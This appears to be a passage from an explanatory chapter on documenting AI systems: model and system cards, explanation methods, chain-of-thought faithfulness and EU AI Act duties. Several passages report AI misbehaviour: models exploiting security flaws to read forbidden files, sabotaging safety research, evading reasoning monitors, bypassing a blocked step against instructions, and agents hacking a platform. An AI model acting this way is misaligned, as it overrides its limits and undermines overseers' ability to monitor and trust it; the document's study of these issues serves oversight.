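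Text takes up almost no storage, but checkpoints are large. Each of OPT-175B's weights took up two bytes, and its optimiser added two four-byte numbers per weight, so a full checkpoint took up at least 1.75 terabytes. Saving one a day for 56 days would fill at least 98 terabytes. A reasonable compromise is to keep recent checkpoints in full, delete most of the older ones after a few weeks, and always keep those from just before a jump in the loss or a human intervention.

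The harder problem with activity logs is that users' privacy conflicts with the needs of a later investigation. The law sets some minimum periods for keeping these logs. Removing sensitive details before sharing a log helps, but it is easy to do badly. In its OPT logbook, Meta calls its computing provider only "cloud" or "CSP". Lockwood worked out that it was Microsoft Azure from a companion logbook, where the same tools have "azure" in their names.

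AI agents can now run experiments faster than people can read about them. Wang and colleagues' agents made about 24,700 attempts to measure individual results, too many for people to check individually, so the researchers relied mainly on automated checks. Their AI auditor uses timestamps to confirm that an experiment ran before the agent reported its score, and checksums to confirm that the scripts it inspects are the ones on record. When one AI system reports a violation, a second tries to refute it. The agents that prepared the reproduction packages also had to record the data, method and measure before each scored run, and to record a reason for every failure.

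A team that relies on agents could adopt the same rules and have people review only the runs that lead to a released model. As in an incident investigation, the reasons agents write down deserve less trust than the checksums.

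## Writing and checking model cards, datasheets and system cards

A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs a much shorter document than the experiment log its engineers use, one that states what the model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Developers publish datasheets for datasets, model cards for trained models, and system cards for whole products, including the filters and other safeguards around a model.

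### Where the documents came from

Electronic components come with a datasheet giving their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. The answers help other people choose suitable data. Writing them also makes the creators think about what they are doing, so Gebru and colleagues want people, not software, to write datasheets and to read every question before collecting any data.

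One datasheet question is whether the data are a representative sample of a larger set. An honest answer would have shown that the lender's file of past loans was skewed, but a careless one would have missed it. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a companion document for models, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. At the time, people were discovering serious errors only after models went into use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with colleagues that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections:

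- model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence
- intended use, including uses the developer rules out
- factors, meaning the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might affect performance
- metrics, including the threshold at which a score leads to a decision
- evaluation data
- training data, as far as the developer can disclose them
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
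- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The intended readers of a model card include software developers, organisations choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by the model's decisions, who could use the card to seek a remedy.

A model card covers only the model, not the rest of the product. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised the system card because risk depends on how the data, model and product fit together. Meta's early example covered how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed (Samadi, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*). Fakier, in *System Cards Go Hard*, suggests that the first system card released with a model may have been the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Today's system cards usually cover a model's abilities, safety tests, limits and safeguards. They have no agreed template, so each developer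 decides what to include.

*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* warns against using evidence about a model to support a claim about the system around it, or the reverse. For example, if a company tests a chatbot with its filters on, the results do not show how the model behaves for a customer who runs it without them.

### A card for a hospital risk model

Suppose a supplier sells a model called WardRisk that predicts which patients on ordinary wards will need intensive care within 24 hours. These are the key entries of its model card.

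| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Version | WardRisk 2.3, 4 May 2026. Alert threshold 0.30. |
| Intended use | Helping ward nurses decide which adult patients to check first. A nurse should see the patient within 30 minutes of an alert. |
| Excluded uses | Children, pregnant patients, and any decision to discharge a patient or refuse intensive care. |
| Evaluation data | 20,000 admissions to two city hospitals, January to June 2025, none of them in the training data. 800 led to intensive care. Only scores from before a doctor requested the transfer count. |
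| Overall result | Alerts on 2,400 admissions, 600 of which led to intensive care. The model caught 75% of transfers, with three false alarms for each correct alert. |
| Known failures | Caught only 18 of 40 transfers among dialysis patients (45%, 95% interval 31% to 60%). Unreliable before the first blood results arrive. Nobody has tested it in rural hospitals. |

The rule about which scores count matters because Epic's sepsis model looked far better when researchers included scores from after treatment had begun.

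The card also breaks the result down by age and sex.

| Group | Admissions | Transfers | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men under 65 | 5,200 | 160 | 131 (82%) | 75% to 87% |
| Women under 65 | 5,800 | 140 | 112 (80%) | 73% to 86% |
| Men 65 and over | 4,400 | 270 | 211 (78%) | 73% to 83% |
| Women 65 and over | 4,600 | 230 | 146 (63%) | 57% to 69% |

If the supplier had reported age and sex separately, the lowest figures would have been 71% for older patients and 70% for women, hiding the 63% for older women. This is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for results for combinations of groups. The interval for older women lies entirely below the other three, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

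The entry on dialysis patients lets a hospital switch off alerts for them, or keep the alerts and carry on checking those patients as often as before. A hospital couldn't act on a vaguer entry such as "Performance may vary across patient populations. Clinicians should use their judgement", which is true of every medical model. Mitchell and colleagues also give specific examples of excluded uses, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

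### How to check a card

1. Match each claim to evidence. Split the card into separate claims and mark each one as supported, partly supported or unsupported. If WardRisk's sales brochure calls it "proven in all hospital settings", that claim is unsupported, because the only tests took place in two city hospitals.

2. Look for missing sections. Mitchell and colleagues' nine headings make a good list for a model card. For datasheets, *AI Data Development* (2025) gives a clear entry 1, a vague one 0 and a missing one −1. Keep the individual marks as well as the total, because a datasheet with ten vague entries gets the same total as one with five clear entries and five missing ones. "Nobody has tested this" counts as a clear entry, and often a useful one.

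3. Confirm that the card describes the deployed version. Compare the version number, threshold and other settings with those on the hospital's own computers. This can be harder with a chatbot. When a safeguard flagged a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company's coding tool could pass it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

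4. Rerun one reported result, preferably the one that matters most to the decision. If the supplier hands over the model's saved scores and the patients' outcomes, the hospital can recalculate the 63% for older women in a few minutes. This checks the arithmetic. Running the model on the hospital's own past patients is a different test, which shows whether the figure holds there. Suppose the hospital finds 50 transfers among older women and the model caught 26 of them (52%). That is 11 points worse than the card, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 points better to 27 points worse. The hospital needs more cases before it can tell whether the model does worse on its patients.

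5. Ask who reviewed the card. Find out who employs the reviewers, who paid them, what they had access to and whether they were free to publish bad results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every report of an evaluation give its background, its design choices and the reasons for them, either separately or inside a model or system card.

The first two steps require only the card, and anyone can do them in an afternoon. They can reveal omissions and unsupported claims, but not whether a reported number is false.

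### The quality of published cards

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

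| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but not how well it worked or where it failed. Even a section with the right heading could contain little useful information. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections gave results, so about 4% of all the cards had them, though the software that sorted the text may have missed some. Model-building tools automatically generated about 85% of the environmental sections.

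Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding detailed model cards increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. In the first batch of 26 models, average weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group.

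Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because in 2022 Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads. Together, the two results are weak evidence that cards increase downloads. A download also doesn't show whether the person then used the model for a suitable purpose.

More recent audits find better coverage of some subjects, but cards still emphasise technical detail and good results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered how to interpret the model's decisions. These figures do not show that cards have improved since 2022, because this audit used a much smaller sample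 and a different method of judging cards. The 100 cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard to compare models or to check by heading whether an entry is missing.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten model cards and three earlier studies of model cards against 26 guidelines on ethics and AI. Developers mostly wrote about capability and reliability and neglected explainability, fairness and users' freedom to make their own decisions.

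It is easier to check whether a document covers a subject than whether what it says is true. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the public documents for each of 50 AI models covered 23 subjects in detail, superficially or not at all. This cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. However, how open a company appears depends on the questions used. In the same month, xAI came joint last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, partly because Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks for safety tests and serious risks, whereas the index focuses much more on data, computing power and what happens after release.

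In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule checked whether evidence supported 412 claims developers had made about safety, evaluation and alignment in 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests language models. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, and 20.1% had no support, so readers can't tell whether those are true. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

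The most detailed recent audit of a system card is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because these depended on Anthropic's internal software, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to customers. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about leakage of test questions into training data, although it had stopped disclosing some of the details.

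Simula also found unfavorable results where readers could easily miss them. For example, Anthropic reported under a reassuring headline that the British government's AI testing institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers short of time should look first for results that got worse since the previous version.

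### System cards from four developers

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) is dated 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. Meta's nearest equivalent is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), an article about its Muse agent by one of its vice-presidents.

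| Developer | Date of document | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 319 pages |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | More than 70 pages |
| Google | October 2026 | More than 90 pages |
| Meta | 8 September 2026 | A 20-minute read |

The page count for Anthropic comes from a review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described its safety work two weeks later. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described the model as "rolling out soon", so the gap does not show that people used it without any safety information. Meta's article came out a month before the company launched its Muse Wonder models (*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, Meta, 2026), so a customer would have to ask Meta which parts of the article still apply to the launched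 models. It is unclear whether Meta has also published a system card for Muse Wonder.

The OpenAI and Google documents both cover dangerous capabilities (such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks), resistance to users who try to bypass the safeguards, and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI also devotes about 28 pages to monitorability, which is how well people or other software can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. Google separately assesses harmful manipulation. Meta's article is narrower and explains how the agent works so that users can judge how far to trust it.

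Page count is a poor guide to whether a card answers a particular question. OpenAI's card covers data and training in about a page, starting on page 6, and Google's also gives model training about a page. Anthropic's card is several times longer than most readers need, yet it leaves out the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*. An engineer trying to rebuild any of these models would learn very little from the cards, while a bank worried about hidden instructions on web pages would find whole sections on the subject. Length can also make the few results that have changed harder to find. It is better to list the questions that matter for the decision and count how many the card answers.

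### Objections and replies

Developers write their own cards and have an interest in making their products look good, but only they have the training records, and they do publish unflattering results. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a security flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach. However, Simula's example shows that a company can include a bad result and still play it down. Outside tests help with this only if the testers can publish their own account.

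Few people audit the cards. Liang and colleagues point out that Hugging Face cards are not peer reviewed. According to *PASTA* (2026), most regulatory audits of AI systems rely on documentation as their main evidence, so an error in the documents can carry over into the audit. Publication does at least allow corrections. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) shows that, one day after releasing the card, the company removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, it corrected several figures labeled with the wrong model's name. These corrections mostly concern labels and descriptions, which are easier to check than the tests behind them.

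Auditors with private access could check more. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that companies increasingly share information privately. This may help a regulator, but hospitals and other customers still have only the published card.

The cards may also go largely unread. Anthropic alone issued four for its Mythos and Fable models between April and November 2026, and the one for version 5.1 was more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Even Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews new system cards, tries to skip the many passages that are included "in case something goes wrong" and contain nothing unexpected (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

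Those passages can still be useful later, when an investigator may need to know what a company had tested before release. Reviews like Mowshowitz's also pass on the main points to people who will never open the card. Developers offer short summaries too, such as OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and refers readers to the full card. These summaries are quicker to read, but the company can still choose what goes into them to suit its own interests.

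### Whether cards reduce failures

There is some evidence that cards help people understand models. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues that found interactive cards better supported users' understanding of how a model behaves. Momeni and colleagues' sessions with social-science code suggest that better documentation prevents some technical errors. But using a model safely takes more than understanding it and getting its code to run.

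None of these studies counted failures in use, so they do not link cards to fewer failures. Comparing documented models with undocumented ones would not show whether cards help, because careful developers probably write better cards and build better models. A fairer test would be to randomly give some hospitals a vague card and others a detailed one for the same model, then count how often staff used the model on excluded patients and how long known faults went unnoticed. Researchers would need to protect patients during the trial, for instance by testing the cards on simulated cases first.

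## Explaining decisions and testing the explanations

A model card describes a model's performance over thousands of cases, but the plumber whom the lender refused needs the reasons for one decision, as did the parents in the Dutch childcare-benefit case. The reasons have to be detailed enough for the plumber to spot a wrong entry or argue against an unfair rule, and for the lender's staff to correct the mistake.

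The lender could use a model simple enough for people to read. Or it could keep a complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to estimate how much each input mattered. If it used a language model, it could ask the model to write out its reasons.

### One refusal explained in two ways

Suppose the lender uses a table of points. Every applicant starts with 70 and needs at least 50 to get a loan.

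| Applicant | Points |
|---|---:|
| Missed a payment in the past year | −20 |
| Has debts of more than half a year's income | −10 |
| Is self-employed | −5 |
| Is self-employed and has debts of more than half a year's income | a further −10 |

The plumber has missed no payments but has large debts, so scores 70 − 10 − 5 − 10 = 45. The table is the whole model, so these deductions are the actual reasons. If the lender has wrongly recorded the debts as large, the plumber can work out that the correct entry would give 65 points and a loan. The plumber can also show that a salaried applicant with the same debts and payment record would score 60.

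This is an additive model, which converts each input into points separately and adds them up. *DNAMite* (2024) gives the general form as f(X) = β₀ + f₁(X₁) + … + fₚ(Xₚ), where β₀ is the starting score and each f converts one input into points. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, as in the last row of the table.

Now suppose that a neural network produces exactly the same scores but nobody can read its rules. The lender could use SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among the players who earned it. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the inputs are the players, and that their shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. The share of input i is

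φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the plumber's values and the rest vary as they do among all applicants. The first bracket is the chance that the inputs in S, and no others, come before i in a random order.

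Suppose a quarter of applicants have missed a payment, half have large debts and a fifth are self-employed, with no connection between the three. The average scores are then as follows.

| Fixed at the plumber's values | Payment record varies | Payment record also fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither debts nor employment | 58 | 63 |
| Debts | 52 | 57 |
| Employment | 50 | 55 |
| Debts and employment | 40 | 45 |

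For debts, the formula gives

⅓(52 − 58) + ⅙(57 − 63) + ⅙(40 − 50) + ⅓(45 − 55) = −8

The same calculation gives −10 for self-employment and +5 for the clean payment record. Together with the earlier result, these add up to −13, the gap between the average of 58 and the plumber's 45.

These figures are correct but easy to misread. A reader might infer from the −10 share for self-employment that an otherwise identical salaried applicant would have scored 55, but the model would give 60. The method splits the extra deduction for being both self-employed and in debt between the two inputs, so the shares don't show it separately. The shares also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compared the plumber only with other self-employed applicants, self-employment would get a share of zero, even though a salaried applicant would have got the loan.

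A model with three inputs requires eight averages, but one with 30 requires more than a billion, so software has to approximate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose approximations assume that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. The plumber's model is not linear.

### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining complex ones. A post hoc explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because then people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader cannot tell whether it is wrong in their own case.

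An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other information correlated with race. The formula could have fitted the scores well whether or not COMPAS used race.

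Complexity also leads to clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin describes a three-rule alternative that a machine-learning algorithm found. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

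Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that readable models make more errors, at least for data arranged in tables with meaningful columns. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. Rudin sees this as giving designers a choice, while D'Amour and colleagues saw it as a danger because training might produce any of the models.

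Some recent evidence supports Rudin on this kind of data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a readable additive model with more complex ones. The readable model scored 0.8430 for predictive performance, and four of the complex models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The readable model also processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the best of the four took 19 minutes.

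Readable models are sometimes less accurate, though. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which complex models were slightly more accurate, and a study of policy decisions that found readable models no easier to explain than complex ones. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives one reason this can happen. Additive models with terms for pairs of inputs can have curves so irregular that a practitioner cannot interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. Koike's simpler version was about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets. A buyer should therefore ask to see the curves before accepting a supplier's claim that a model is readable.

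Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's answer is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of its training pictures and adding up the similarities. The network actually calculates its answer from these comparisons, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. For text, no readable model comes close to a large language model at answering open-ended questions, so an organisation has to either accept an imperfect explanation or not use the language model.

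Rudin would like to ban complex models from some high-stakes uses when a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal is to require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate a readable one would be. This requirement seems reasonable for decisions about loans and benefits, where the data usually fit in a table.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

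An explanation must reflect what the model did, which researchers call faithfulness, and help people catch the model's errors. A readable model is automatically faithful, but it doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment on the second test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had biased the model. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

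One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted features that reveal age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, from the 73.0% they achieved alone.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
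|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by only 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore did not show that they help, but it did not rule out a useful effect, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the loss in accuracy. The heat maps seem to have been faithful enough, because they highlighted the bones, but clinicians still had to realise what this meant and disregard the prediction.

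The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. This was one of only eight studies in the review (15.7%) with a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise rated explanations based on altered images above two other kinds for understanding, trust and satisfaction. More trust is not always an improvement, because people should trust a model less when it is wrong.

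Both of the experiments with clinicians tested heat maps, so they do not settle whether a table of points would help people more.

### What a language model's stated reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this text can be unfaithful, each needing a different test.

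| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer that was already fixed | Add a hint that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words do not describe it | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, then check whether the answers get worse |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, then check whether the answers get worse |

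In a 2025 study summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more encouraging study, in which three reasoning models gave substantially more faithful explanations than models without reasoning training, although the study tested only one kind of hint.

Part of the difference may come from the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. It also cites a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after their answer was fixed. A language model could probably decide a simple loan application without writing out any reasoning first, so its stated reasons for such a decision deserve extra suspicion.

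Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how far explanations help people or software to predict what a model will do. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000. Five other models then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar case, usually one that differed in no more than two characteristics. They did this with and without the first model's explanation. The score is

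gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Their explanations were also more useful than those that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

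So these explanations contain information about how a model decides. But 5% to 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had read only the first explanation would not have suspected that sex made a difference.

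A single explanation is also weak evidence because a language model's explanations can vary between runs, just as its answers do (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The paper adds that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. If the lender asks for reasons a week after the refusal, it may get a plausible account of a decision that the model would no longer make.

Stated reasoning may also be becoming less informative. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still readable. According to Davies and Bearman, none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Results for 2025 models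 may therefore be too optimistic for newer ones.

### Inspecting a model's internal computations

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it works. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions. They first used AI agents to find unexpected behaviours and edit the prompts to see what changed those behaviours, collecting 30 responses each time. In one case, misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error.

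They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Opus predicted the results no better with any of the three tools than from the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

These tools can still detect things that a transcript does not show, such as signs that a model has recognised a test or is concealing something. Anthropic uses them this way for its system cards. They might also do better on complicated behaviour than they did in the study, where most cases were simple. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as no more than suggestive. The best check is to change the prompt or the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, although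 designing a change that isolates one cause is often hard.

### Investigating a single decision

An investigator can test a loan decision the same way, by resubmitting the plumber's application with "salaried" in place of "self-employed". If the model now approves it, employment status made the difference, whatever reason the lender gave. The test requires the exact version of the model that made the decision.

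For language models, *Model Incrimination* recommends reading the stated reasoning for possible causes and then testing them by changing the model's situation. In an example from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a check to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked it from saving its work. In 13% of runs it bypassed the block, violating its instructions, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work fixing the errors would take. If it was avoiding work, it should have broken the rule less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did.

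An investigator who does a single rerun has an 87% chance of missing a behaviour this rare. With 30 reruns, the chance falls below 2%. To rerun an agent's task, the investigator needs at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were. Even then, websites and other outside services may have changed.

Outsiders also need the company's cooperation. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Anthropic has given the evaluator METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, to investigate incidents in which Claude was mistakenly connected to the internet during security tests. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says its system for monitoring stated reasoning would probably have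 caught the agents, but it was not running at the time.

The experiments with clinicians matter when an investigator has to decide whether the lack of an explanation contributed to a failure. If a doctor followed a biased model that gave no reasons, Jabbour and colleagues' results do not support the conclusion that a heat map would have prevented the mistake. Without other evidence, the investigator cannot tell whether it would have. The argument that missing reasons contributed is stronger in the lender's case if the plumber would have appealed on seeing the points table and the lender had a working appeals process. The missing reasons then likely made the failure last longer.

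## Meeting legal duties to document, log and report

The lender could decide whether to log its retraining and whether to give the plumber a reason. European and American laws are starting to make some of these steps mandatory, but the European rules that would cover the lender do not apply until December 2027.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has its most detailed record-keeping rules for "high-risk" systems. These include models that score people's creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it. The lender is both, because it trained the model it uses.

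According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 11 of the current Act requires a provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe the system's design, where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned the data, and any later changes. It must also include signed and dated test reports. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. The lender's analyst would therefore have had to record where the file of past loans came from.

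Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short. By the time the branch manager complained in November, the lender could have deleted the logs from March and April, unless banking rules required it to keep them longer.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The plumber could then learn that debts and self-employment had counted against the application. But the Article sets no test of whether the explanation is faithful to the system, so a list of SHAP shares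 might be enough, even though it is easy to misread. A plumber refused today would have to rely on European data protection law, which already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before many of the rules would have started. The lawmakers explained that compliance had been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

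The amendments kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and for incident reports on high-risk systems. But both depend on the rules that define a high-risk system, which the amendments postponed, so it is hard to see how anyone could use either before December 2027.

A system already in use when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The wording is unclear on whether retraining on new data, as the lender did, counts as a significant design change.

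### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, they have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer must write technical documentation for the regulator, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of some openly licensed models only have to publish the summary and follow a copyright policy.

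For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines, which Nolan (2026) wrongly attributes to Article 55 in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

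The code also requires a root-cause analysis. The developer must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Of the duties described here, this is the closest to the investigation procedure set out earlier, although it does not require the developer to identify who lacked which information.

### California and New York

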